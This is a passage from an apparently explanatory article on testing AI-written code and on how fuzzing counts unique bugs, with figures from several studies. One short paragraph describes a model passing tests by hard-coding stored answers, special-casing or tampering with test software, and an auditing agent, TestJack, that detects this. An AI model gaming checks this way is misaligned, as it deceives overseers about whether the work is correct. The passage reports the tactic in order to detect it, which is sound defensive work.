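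CodeHacker treats the contest site's official verdict as the truth. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) checked such verdicts for 106 problems from the Japanese site AtCoder. Five coding agents were given each problem statement and one accepted solution, and each agent wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The researchers then ran these inputs on 20,375 submitted programs that AtCoder had accepted. The agents never saw these programs or the official tests.

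The inputs written by OpenAI's Codex produced repeatable failures in 729 accepted programs, judged against expected outputs that eight accepted solutions had agreed on. For 125 of the 729, a vote among 80 accepted programs contradicted those outputs, and another 15 differed only by rounding. Excluding both groups left 589 faulty programs. Of these, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed, so an oracle that detected only crashes would have found fewer than 8 per cent of them.

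Together, the five agents exposed at least 906 faulty programs, though not 906 distinct bugs. Xie and colleagues sorted the 589 programs from Codex into 224 families of bug. They also excluded 1,094 programs because every input that made them fail was invalid, such as a graph with a cycle when the problem rules out cycles. Without that check, more than half of the reported failures would have been false alarms. After these corrections, human reviewers examined a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

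The official suites were still slightly better overall, catching 93.6 per cent of a large set of known faulty programs, compared with 91.9 to 93.2 per cent for the agents' suites. Each kind missed faults that the other found, so a tester does best to use both.

A program can also pass by exploiting the tests. A model that has seen the three test lists for the even-sum task could write a program that returns three stored answers. *TestJack* (2026) describes an agent that audits passing code for hard-coded answers, special cases and tampering with the test software, then writes tests to demonstrate the problem. A second agent checks those tests against the task's instructions, because an auditor that is too strict would raise false alarms.

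### Properties that a correct answer must have

A tester without a reference solution may still know something about the right answer. In the even-sum task, swapping the items at index 1 and index 8 cannot change the total. A fuzzer can generate lists, make the swap and compare the two results. This exposes `lst[1:8]` whenever the two items differ and at least one is a non-zero even number. The check would miss a program that always returns 0, because the swap doesn't change its result.

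Property-based testing applies this idea, and its weak point is the choice of properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers properties a piece of code should have and then tests them (*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. A wrongly inferred property would produce a false alarm, so the researchers validated the reports extensively by hand before sending them to developers.

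### Comparing a model's answers with one another

If a model writes two programs for the same task and they return different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this observation into a measure called incoherence. Let P and Q be two programs that the model writes independently for task d, X a random input, and f the correct function, which the tester does not know. Then:

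- Error: E(d) = Pr[P(X) ≠ f(X)], the chance that a program gives a wrong answer.
- Incoherence: I(d) = Pr[P(X) ≠ Q(X)], the chance that two programs give different answers.

When P(X) and Q(X) differ, at least one of them does not equal f(X) and is therefore wrong. Each is wrong with probability E(d), so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2E(d). Therefore I(d) ≤ 2E(d), which means the error is at least half the incoherence.

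Suppose a model writes ten programs for the even-sum task, seven with `lst[1:9]`, which is correct, and three with `lst[1:8]`, which is wrong. The tester runs them on long random lists, and the two versions give different answers on about half of the lists. The error is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Two programs drawn at random (possibly the same one twice) are of different versions with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the incoherence is 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.21, below the limit of 0.30. If seven programs were wrong and three were right, the incoherence would still be 0.21, because it does not depend on which version is correct. If all ten were wrong in the same way, the error would be 0.5 and the incoherence would be zero.

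Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 426 simple Python tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a fuzzer supplied 1,000 inputs. The averages were as follows:

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 10.5% | 30.1% |
| Incoherence | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 66% | 69% |
| Error on tasks where the programs never disagreed | 4.7% | 18.7% |
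| Rank correlation with an evaluation that uses reference solutions | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The abstract describes the third row as two-thirds of incorrect programs, but the figures in that row are for tasks. On the other third of the tasks with errors, all ten programs gave the same answers, at least on the pairs and inputs compared. The expected error is therefore lower when the programs agree, but not zero. On MBPP, programs that agreed were still wrong almost a fifth of the time.

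The last row compares two rankings of the 16 models, one by the number of tasks with no observed error and the other by the number with no observed disagreement. A value of 1 would mean the same order. The agreement is impressive for a method that needs no reference solutions, but the models ranged from small open ones to the best of early 2025, and models that differ widely are easier to rank. The order of two models of similar ability can differ between the two measures. On MBPP, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average error than GPT-4o (29.6 per cent against 27.7) but a lower average incoherence (10.0 against 11.2).

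Incoherence also depends on how much a model varies its answers. When Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1, the share of faulty MBPP tasks they detected rose from 54 to 81 per cent. A model that always makes the same mistake scores better on this measure than one that makes it half the time.

### Errors that programs share

Comparing programs works poorly if they tend to fail on the same tests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models, five programming languages and 224 contest problems. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures on average. If they share all three, that is 3 standard deviations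 above the number expected by chance.

About 66 per cent of the pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 72 per cent on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. The overlap was greatest between programs from the same model. Asking the model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference, so a tester who wants independent answers should use different models instead of different prompts.

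These figures overstate the problem for incoherence in two ways. The formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, but even unrelated programs tend to fail the hardest ones. Two programs can also fail the same test with different wrong answers, so comparing them still reveals an error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured identical mistakes directly, though in formal specifications, which are precise logical statements of what a program should do. When two specifications from the same model were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25 per cent of the time on HumanEval tasks and 10 per cent on a set of contest problems. Writing the two in different formal languages lowered these figures only to 22 and 6 per cent.

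Different agents can also make the same mistake. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions, in different languages and from different agents, calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a much smaller circle can enclose them if they lie nearly in a line. The answer is yes or no, so all the versions that got it wrong gave the same answer.

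A majority vote among several programs has the same weakness. Voting helped on average in Ron and colleagues' study, where groups of three versions failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single versions. But Xie and colleagues found 15 test inputs on which several model-written programs gave the same wrong answer and outvoted the correct one, so a tester who relied on the vote would have blamed the correct programs.

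*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads a task can write tests that share its mistake. Similarly, one model could get both of AutoCode's solutions wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misreading from the first agent's code or notes. It is an open question whether the second agent must also run on a different model.

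### When the task is at fault

Everything so far assumes that the task has one correct answer. If the task is ambiguous, as in the "positions 1 to 8" version of the even-sum task, two reasonable programs can disagree, and incoherence will indicate an error even though neither is wrong. When a model's answers fall into two groups, each internally consistent, the tester should reread the task before counting a failure.

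Such faults are common even in benchmarks that experts have checked. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent reads a report of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests from the developers' own fix then judge the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

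- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that the task did not mention. One suite imported a function named `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features. The developers of the mathematics package SymPy had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.
- The other 5.1 per cent had various other problems.

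The flawed tasks make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark, but well over half of the tasks on which o3 was unreliable. As with AutoCode's tests, false failures make up a larger share of a more capable model's failures, so the tester should check the failing cases first.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The models may have passed others from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task did not mention. The model's reasoning showed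 that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the task or the program is at fault. In the missile task, some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the opposite side, which is mathematically equivalent. But the specification also required a comparison that ignores tiny differences, and with that rule the two methods gave different results for angles very close to the limit. Ron and colleagues counted these as failures but attributed them to an ambiguity in the specification. Human reviewers do not settle every such case. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers rejected 249 tasks, while a review by agents under a researcher's supervision rejected 200.

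### When the model fails only sometimes

Even a perfect oracle judges only one attempt at a time. Suppose a model attempts the even-sum task ten times and fails three times. Whether it has failed the task depends on the rule. The three rules below are those behind Turbulence's accuracy, consistent correctness and correctness potential:

| Rule | The task counts as failed if | Result here |
|---|---|---|
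| Single attempt | One randomly chosen attempt fails | Failed with probability 0.3 |
| Every attempt must pass | At least one of the ten fails | Failed |
| One success is enough | All ten fail | Not failed |

Published scores usually follow the first or the third rule, under the name pass@k. This is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. If c of n attempts passed, the usual estimate is:

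pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With seven passes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 0.7 and pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.992. The chance that three attempts all pass is C(7, 3) / C(10, 3) = 35/120, or 0.29. The same ten runs can therefore give a score of 99 per cent or 29 per cent, depending on whether at least one of three attempts must pass or all three must.

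The rule can also affect the ranking of models. On HumanEval's original tests, the open model CodeLlama-34B scored 52.0 per cent at pass@1, far below ChatGPT's 69.4, but its 95.0 at pass@100 was slightly above ChatGPT's 94.0. On the stricter EvalPlus tests, ChatGPT led at both. Weak tests distort pass@100 in particular, because a model has a hundred chances to pass them with a wrong program.

In a fuzzing campaign, the second rule yields the most failing cases, but the count grows with the number of attempts. A task that the model fails 1 per cent of the time has a 10 per cent chance of being counted as failed after ten attempts, and a 63 per cent chance after a hundred. False alarms also accumulate. If a server timeout spoils 1 per cent of attempts at random, about a tenth of the tasks that the model always solves will be counted as failed after ten attempts each.

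The third rule suits a tester who wants to know what a model cannot do at all. The first is closest to the experience of someone who asks for a program once and uses the result. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a single attempt fails, since three failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the tester records the number of attempts and failures for every task, others can apply whichever rule they need.

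## How does software fuzzing count unique bugs?

The number of failing inputs a fuzzer saves is a poor guide to the number of bugs. In one set of experiments, two fuzzers saved 57,142 inputs that crashed `cxxfilt`, a utility that turns the encoded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones. That count already excluded inputs the fuzzers classed as repeats. Nine repairs to `cxxfilt` stopped all but about a hundred of the saved inputs from crashing it.

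Klees, Ruef and colleagues ran these experiments for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), after surveying 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers. Only about a quarter counted bugs directly. Fourteen relied on one of two automatic rules for grouping crashing inputs. If those rules miscount, a new fuzzer can look better than an old one without finding any more bugs.

### One fix, one bug

Klees and colleagues concede that what makes a bug distinct is subjective. They use the usual rule that a bug is whatever a single minimal fix removes. If a developer repairs five faults in one change, counting fixes gives one bug instead of five. A change can also stop a crash without repairing anything, for example by rearranging memory so that a stray read lands somewhere harmless.

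The rule also can't be applied until the bugs are fixed, which is usually long after the campaign. Until then, someone has to work out the cause of each crash by hand. Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) report that this typically took them between 30 minutes and four hours per bug in *FirmReBugger*, a study of fuzzers for firmware (the software built into devices). Most testers therefore begin with an automatic rule.

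### Automatic grouping

The oldest of these rules uses the call stack, the list of functions active when the program crashes, each called by the one below it. A tool converts the top few functions, often three to five, into a short code called a stack hash. If two crashes have the same hash, they count as one bug.

In this example, adapted from Klees and colleagues, the function `output` crashes whenever it receives a corrupted string. Two faulty functions, `format` and `trim`, corrupt strings and pass them on. The arrows mean "called by":

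```
Crash 1:  output <- prepare <- format <- f
Crash 2:  output <- prepare <- format <- g
Crash 3:  output <- prepare <- trim   <- h
```

There are two bugs here. Hashing the top two functions gives a count of one, because all three crashes match. Hashing the top three gives the correct count of two, and hashing the top four gives three. The correct number of functions to hash might be different in another program.

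AFL uses coverage profiles to identify unique crashes. It treats a crash as unique if the run made a jump that no earlier crash made, or missed a jump that all earlier crashes made. Suppose a program takes one branch if its input starts with `a` and another if it doesn't, and both branches then call the same faulty function. AFL will save two "unique" crashes for one bug. Most programs have many harmless branches before the fault, and each can add to the count.

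A crash signature combines the type of error with the place where it happened. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses the error type and up to three function names, so the first crash above might become `heap-buffer-overflow|output|prepare|format`. For compilers, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues combine the main error message with the stack trace, after removing details that vary between runs, such as memory addresses. Including the error type separates two bugs that crash the same function in different ways, but it also counts a single bug twice if it can cause two types of error.

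Root-cause methods look for the fault itself instead of the place where the program crashed. RETracer, a tool that Manès and colleagues describe, traces the data backwards from the crash. In the example, the trace would ideally lead from `output` back to `format` or `trim`. *FuzzerAid* (2022) groups crashes by "fault signatures" that are meant to capture the cause.

*GPTrace* (2025) uses a language model to convert stack traces and error reports into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Grouping crashes by their embeddings is less sensitive to small differences that would change a hash. The paper measures overcounting as the number of groups containing crashes from one bug, minus 1, so a bug whose crashes are all in one group scores zero. For the three types of bug with the most overcounting, nine of the 32 bugs accounted for most of it.

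Firmware crashes are especially hard to group. Hardware can interrupt the program at any moment, and Duong and colleagues show how a slightly later interrupt can put an extra function on the call stack, giving one bug two hashes. They also found that two bugs can be counted as one in a program called Gateway, where two buffers can overflow into the same stored function address. The program crashes when it later uses that address, so a rule based on the crash location merges the bugs.

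### Checking the groups against real fixes

To measure these errors, Klees and colleagues built 812 versions of `cxxfilt`, one for each relevant change its developers had made since the version under test. They ran every crashing input on every version and noted which change stopped the crash. They compiled each version with runtime checkers so that a hidden memory error still counted as a crash. They also read the changes that appeared to fix something, and split one that combined several repairs into five.

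The result was nine fixes and therefore nine bugs. The table gives six of them, with stack hashes based on the top three functions:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across all runs, stack hashing gave 595 groups, about 66 times the number of bugs. Coverage profiles gave more than 6,300 times as many groups as there were bugs, but this figure is inflated because AFL compares crashes only within a run, so the total includes the same crash once for every run that found it. Within a single run, stack hashing still gave about a tenth as many groups as coverage profiles.

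Stack hashes can also hide bugs. About 16 per cent of the hashes came from more than one bug, including both hashes for bug G. A tester who kept one input per hash could have thrown away the only two inputs that revealed bug G.

The choice of count changed the outcome of the comparison between AFL and AFLFast, a modified version of AFL meant to find crashes sooner. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes, and a difference that large would have a probability of about one in ten billion if the two were equally good. It found only slightly more bugs per run, with a corresponding probability of 0.066, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison used a single program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs behave the same way. But they cite a study by van Tonder and colleagues that used different programs and also found that both rules overcount.

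### When one bug floods the results

Bugs B, D and E produced 98 per cent of the crashing inputs. Every run found these three bugs, but no run found all nine. Klees and colleagues note that *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (Chen, Groce and colleagues, 2013) found a similarly uneven distribution. When a few bugs cause most of the crashes, one later crash may be more useful than the many before it, because it may be the first sign of a rare bug.

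A bug is easy to overlook when another bug causes most of the crashes. In the firmware of a radio-controlled door lock, one easily triggered bug caused about 1,600 crashes. The developers of the fuzzer Fuzzware reported two bugs in this firmware. Duong and colleagues re-examined the crashes and found a third, which researchers studying five other fuzzers had also missed. They believe it was missed because there were so many crashes.

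A frequent bug can also distort code coverage, which some researchers use to compare fuzzers so that they don't have to count crashes. In the firmware of a thermostat, a memory bug let the fuzzer send the program into code that it could not otherwise reach. More than 35 per cent of the recorded coverage came from this bug and disappeared once Duong and colleagues repaired the program. When repair is not practical, their software can stop a run as soon as it triggers a known bug, so the fuzzer can look for others.

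### Repeated trials

Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs with the same settings can give very different results. On `nm`, a utility that lists the names in a compiled program, one AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, though, AFLFast had the higher median, at 1,239 compared with 448 for AFL. Of the 32 papers in the survey, 17 did not mention the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues infer that each used only one.

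Averages can also mislead, so they recommend the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares every run of one fuzzer with every run of the other and counts how often the first does better. Suppose fuzzer A finds 5, 6 and 8 bugs in three runs, and fuzzer B finds 3, 4 and 7. A does better in seven of the nine pairs. If the fuzzers were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 40 per cent of the time. Even if A did better in all nine pairs, the probability would be 10 per cent, so three runs each can't give a significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. With 30 runs each on the image converter `gif2png`, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference was not significant.

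The length of the runs also matters. In another experiment on `nm`, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0, but after 24 hours AFL was ahead by 14 to 8. Both differences were significant. Seeds had an even larger effect. AFLFast's wide lead on `nm` came from runs that started with an empty file. When the runs started with a small valid program, the medians were 24 and 23. Klees and colleagues recommend runs of at least 24 hours and several sets of seeds, including an empty one. They acknowledge that the differences, measured here in crashes, might be smaller for bugs.

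Poor comparisons continued after this advice. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) retested fuzzers that use neural networks to choose their mutations. These fuzzers did not perform as well as originally claimed, and ordinary fuzzers almost always did better. One likely reason for the original claims is that the earlier studies had run the ordinary fuzzers in slow configurations.

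### Benchmarks with known bugs

Testers can avoid most of the grouping problem by fuzzing programs whose bugs they already know. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) puts 118 real bugs back into recent versions of seven popular open-source programs by undoing the fixes. A check beside each bug records whether a run has reached the faulty code and whether it has met the exact conditions that trigger the bug. A triggered bug counts as detected only if the fuzzer also registers a failure, such as a crash.

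A bug in the image library `libpng` shows how a fuzzer can reach a bug without triggering it. The program multiplies an image's width by its number of colour channels, adds 1, and later divides by the result. For a width of 1,431,655,765 and three channels, the result is one more than a 32-bit number can hold, so it wraps round to zero and the division fails. Many images cause the program to run this line, but almost none have that width. Only three of the seven fuzzers that Hazimeh and colleagues tested triggered the bug.

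The checks must not help the fuzzer. An ordinary `if` statement would add a new branch to the program, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would treat reaching it as progress. Magma therefore computes each condition without a branch. Duong and colleagues leave the program unchanged and instead replay the fuzzer's saved inputs afterwards, testing the conditions from outside the program. Both benchmarks ignore everything after the first bug triggered in a run, because the program's state is no longer reliable.

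In ten 24-hour trials per fuzzer and program, the seven fuzzers together reached 74 of Magma's bugs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Longer trials changed the ranking. On the first day honggfuzz was faster, but over a week MOPT-AFL triggered 11 bugs that honggfuzz did not.

The FirmReBugger benchmark covers 187 distinct bugs in 33 firmware programs. Duong and colleagues credit a fuzzer with a bug if at least one of ten trials triggers it. They also measure how reliably the fuzzer finds bugs:

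Consistency(f) = (1 / |B|) × Σ c(f, b) / T

Here B is the set of bugs, T is the number of trials, and c(f, b) is the number of trials in which fuzzer f triggers bug b. Suppose there are 100 bugs. One fuzzer triggers the same 50 in every trial, while another triggers each of the 100 in half of its trials. Both have a consistency of 0.5 and find 50 bugs in an average trial. But over ten trials, the first finds 50 distinct bugs in total and the second finds 100, so a total is hard to interpret without the number of trials.

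How the programs are prepared also affects the count. Earlier researchers had often edited firmware to remove obstacles such as long delays. In a set of programs with these edits, at least one fuzzer triggered 127 of 174 bugs (73 per cent). In a set with the obstacles left in, at least one fuzzer triggered 50 of 117 (43 per cent).

Benchmarks of known bugs do not count a new bug until someone has analysed and added it, and developers can tune a fuzzer to the bugs in the set. The benchmarks also need regular repair. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the maintainers of Magma updated it in 2025, changes to the programs had made 57 of its 138 bugs unusable. In a trial of the new version, which has 127 bugs, AFL++ triggered 40, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10.

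### Different counts for the same compiler

Outside such benchmarks, nobody knows the total number of bugs, and the count depends heavily on how the search begins. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues ran their model-based fuzzer, FunFuzz, on the C compilers in GCC and Clang, both from scratch and with a curated collection of test programs. The collection came from Kitten, a conventional fuzzer that mutates existing programs. They also ran Kitten itself and Fuzz4All, another fuzzer that uses a language model. The table gives the number of unique failures over three 24-hour runs:

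| Fuzzer | GCC | Clang |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All | 5 | 14 |
| Kitten, with its collection | 9 | 26 |
| FunFuzz, from scratch | 14 | 24 |
| FunFuzz, with Kitten's collection | 34 | 52 |

The count for GCC ranged from 5 to 34, even though the compiler was the same throughout. The starting collection more than doubled FunFuzz's count for both compilers. On Clang, it moved FunFuzz from slightly behind Kitten to far ahead.

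Part of the gain may come from speed. In the coverage experiments, FunFuzz processed about 480,000 programs in 24 hours with the collection and 252,000 without it. But speed was not the only reason, because the version with the collection still covered about 7 per cent more of GCC's code when both versions had processed the same number of programs.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then reported the failures to the compilers' developers. Of 119 failures with distinct signatures, the developers had confirmed 80 as real defects when the paper appeared. Nine matched defects that others had already reported, and 30 were still awaiting a decision.

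### Scoring models by the bugs they find

FuzzingBrain-Bench uses crash signatures to compare language models. The crashes happen in open-source software, so a higher count means a model is better at finding bugs in other people's programs, not that its own code fails more often.

Sheng and colleagues built 77 challenges from confirmed bugs in 43 projects. In each challenge, the model receives the project's source code and a harness, a small program that feeds an input to the project. The model has 100 turns and 30 minutes to write inputs that crash the project in as many different ways as possible. It can submit inputs one at a time but cannot run a fuzzer on the graded harness, because the score would then depend on how long the fuzzer ran instead of how well the model understood the code.

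The benchmark runs each input three times and counts it only if all three runs crash with the same signature. This excludes some real bugs. For example, a function that calls itself endlessly may crash at a different point each time and so produce a different signature.

Overcounting is the larger risk, so Sheng and colleagues cap the count at three per challenge:

score = Σ min(3, s) × D

Here s is the number of distinct signatures in a challenge and D is the challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 5. In one challenge of difficulty 2, Claude Opus 4.8 produced eight signatures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced nine. Both received 3 × 2 = 6 points. The cap of three signatures limits how much overcounting can inflate a score, but those three may still come from one bug.

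Opus 4.8 scored 196 of a possible 579 points and crashed the software in 60 challenges. Sonnet 4.6 scored 156 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 58. The models rank in the same order without the cap. However, each model ran the benchmark only once, and Sheng and colleagues set the difficulty levels from the same three models' results, which they acknowledge is circular.

The scores also depend on how many turns a model uses. Opus often stopped early, using a median of 51 turns, while the other two usually used all 100. Sonnet scored slightly higher than Opus on the two easiest levels, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to Opus leaving turns unused.

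## What does fuzzing find in programs written by AI?

Developers can find and repair faults in a program written by an AI agent, as in any other software, so the rule of counting one bug per fix still applies. A tester can also fuzz the program alongside a human-written one that does the same job, as Shafique and colleagues did in September 2026 with ten Linux utilities.

### Ten utilities rebuilt from their manuals

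The new versions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents wrote in C and worked from each utility's manual, without reading or running the original. The work had five stages:

1. An agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and added public tests where they existed.
2. An agent planned the design and listed the points on which the manual was unclear. A person settled these.
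3. Agents wrote the code one feature at a time and reran the tests after each change.
4. An agent with no memory of the earlier work compared the program with the manual and sent it back if anything was missing or wrong.
5. Another fresh agent searched for security flaws, using tools that detect memory errors. This continued until it found nothing serious or had completed 20 rounds.

The agents were not allowed to fuzz their own code, so that the final tests would be independent.

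Shafique and colleagues then fuzzed both versions of each utility. They used the original `fuzz` tools, updated for modern C, to send 4,280 random inputs of up to 100 MB, and randomly switched each command-line option in a chosen pool on or off. They also ran two AFL++ campaigns, one that mutated the input data and another that mutated the options, but AFL++ could not test `less`, which needs a terminal. Each unique failure in the table is a specific bug at a specific line.

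| Utility | Purpose | Lines of code (human / AI) | Failures, human-written | Failures, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | Prints files | 1,583 / 439 | 0 | 0 |
| `dash` | Runs commands | 10,416 / 12,662 | 2 crashes | 0 |
| `dc` | Calculates | 2,809 / 2,572 | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `grep` | Searches text | 8,089 / 4,428 | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| `less` | Displays text by the page | 17,517 / 19,582 | 3 crashes | 0 |
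| `make` | Builds software | 15,158 / 14,378 | 1 crash | 0 |
| `ptx` | Indexes words in context | 3,123 / 1,582 | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| `strings` | Extracts readable text | 991 / 889 | 0 | 0 |
| `tac` | Prints lines in reverse order | 2,140 / 412 | 1 crash, 1 hang | 0 |
| `tnftp` | Transfers files | 9,752 / 9,026 | 7 crashes | 1 crash |

The human-written versions had 19 unique failures and the AI-written versions had 5. Only four of the 24 were found by both kinds of fuzzing, and this overlap can help estimate how many failures both missed.

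Even after careful debugging, these counts depend partly on judgement. The `nmap` command in `tnftp`, which renames files during a transfer, expects a space between two patterns. If the user types a tab instead, the search for a space fails and the program crashes. It crashes in one place when the user calls `nmap` directly and in another when the call goes through the `proxy` command. Shafique and colleagues attribute both crashes to the same parsing defect but count them as two, although one fix to the search might remove both.

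Shared libraries cause a larger discrepancy. Both versions of several utilities use the GNU regular-expression library to interpret search patterns, and both versions of `tnftp` use the libedit library to edit typed commands. A defect in a library counts once for each program it affects. Six of the 24 failures come from the way the GNU library handles certain complex patterns, so one repair to that library might remove all six.

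### Memory errors and hangs

Excluding the library failures, the human-written code had 11 crashes and 2 hangs, and the AI-written code had 2 hangs and no crashes. Many of the 11 crashes came from common C mistakes. For example, `dash` stores characters as signed numbers, so some bytes become negative, and one part of the program used a negative value as a table index. The AI version of `dash` does not index its tables this way. The AI version of `make` limits how deeply macros can call one another, while the original continues until it runs out of stack space.

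Shafique and colleagues conclude that the AI-written code was less prone to memory errors but more likely to hang, for example in infinite loops. Their data support the claim about memory errors better than the claim about hangs. Hangs made up three of the five AI failures and four of the 19 human ones, so they were a larger share of the AI failures, though the AI versions had fewer hangs in total. If the seven hangs had been distributed at random among the 24 failures, three or more would have been in the AI versions about 13 per cent of the time.

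None of the three AI hangs was an infinite loop either. `dc` calculates with numbers of any length, and random input led both versions to raise one huge number to the power of another. `grep` passed patterns with several plus signs in a row to the GNU library, which can double the size of its internal representation with each extra sign, so a pattern with 27 can need more than 100 GB of memory. The AI version of `ptx` rescans the surrounding text for every word, so the work grows with the square of the file's length on a file without line breaks. A 2.6 MB file took more than ten minutes. The only infinite loop was in the human-written `ptx`, where a variable unexpectedly became negative.

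A slow program counts as hung only if it exceeds the tester's time limit, which was 10 seconds when AFL++ flagged `grep`. The number of hangs therefore depends on that limit and on the size of the inputs, but a read outside the bounds of a table is an error regardless of how fast the program runs.

The security audit probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of failure. In `less`, the auditing agents found reads outside allocated memory and more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory, so the first drafts evidently contained memory errors. The agents had good tools for finding these errors. They had also been told to avoid slow algorithms, but the audit concentrated on security flaws, and the slow method in `ptx` remained.

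### Were the AI versions more reliable?

The ratio of nearly four to one is not decisive, because it comes from only ten pairs of programs. The AI version had fewer failures in five pairs, and the counts were equal in the other five. If neither kind of author had an advantage, all five differences would favour the same kind of author about 6 per cent of the time. That probability would fall below 1 per cent if the 24 failures were treated as independent, but bugs in the same program are not independent, and `tnftp` alone accounts for seven of the 19 human failures.

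Program size does not explain the result. The AI versions total about 66,000 lines and the human versions about 72,000, a difference of 8 per cent. The large differences in `cat` and `tac` matter little because those programs are small.

The concern about completeness is harder to dismiss, because a missing feature cannot crash. The agents' version of `less` accepted eleven command-line options that did nothing, and these remained after four rounds of auditing and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The agents' `make` passed all of their own tests and more than 20 audits, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and fixing them took about another week.

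Some of the AI versions also avoided crashes by accepting fewer inputs. The human-written `dash` crashes on an unusual way of marking the end of a block of text, which the AI version rejects as a syntax error. The AI version of `tac` uses a stricter pattern syntax, so it never passes the patterns that trigger the failure to the GNU library. The AI version of `tnftp` avoids one libedit crash because it handles text as single bytes, but it silently discards any accented or non-Latin characters the user types. These choices account for four of the 15 failures found only in the human-written versions. Rejecting a malformed pattern is reasonable, but losing part of a file name could be worse for the user than a crash, even though it counts as a success in crash fuzzing.

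The two sets of programs also had different histories. People had used and repaired the originals for years, and Miller's group had already reported one of the libedit defects in 2022. The new versions had recent, intensive audits. `make` went through fourteen rounds of security auditing alone. To compare the authors more fairly, a tester would have to give the human-written code the same audits before fuzzing it.

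Opus 4.8 may also have learned from the originals during training. Shafique and colleagues acknowledge this, although they noticed no similarities between the two sets of code. A model could reproduce a well-known bug or a good design from its training data without copying any lines. If so, the results would be weaker evidence about programs with no public predecessor.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of memory more directly. Nine models rebuilt existing programs, then repeated the test without being allowed to use the original's programming language, so that they could not simply reproduce its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, three GPT models improved by 4.2 per cent, and the rest hardly changed. The Opus models may have done worse because they had relied on memory, or because they were less skilled in the languages they switched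 to. Banning one language also cannot rule out memory of a program's design.

The study of the utilities supports a narrower claim, that an experienced team can direct agents to produce utilities that withstand random input about as well as release-quality originals, and often better in these ten cases. It doesn't show that a model will do so without such a team, or that the programs do their jobs as well as the originals.

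### How much crash fuzzing misses

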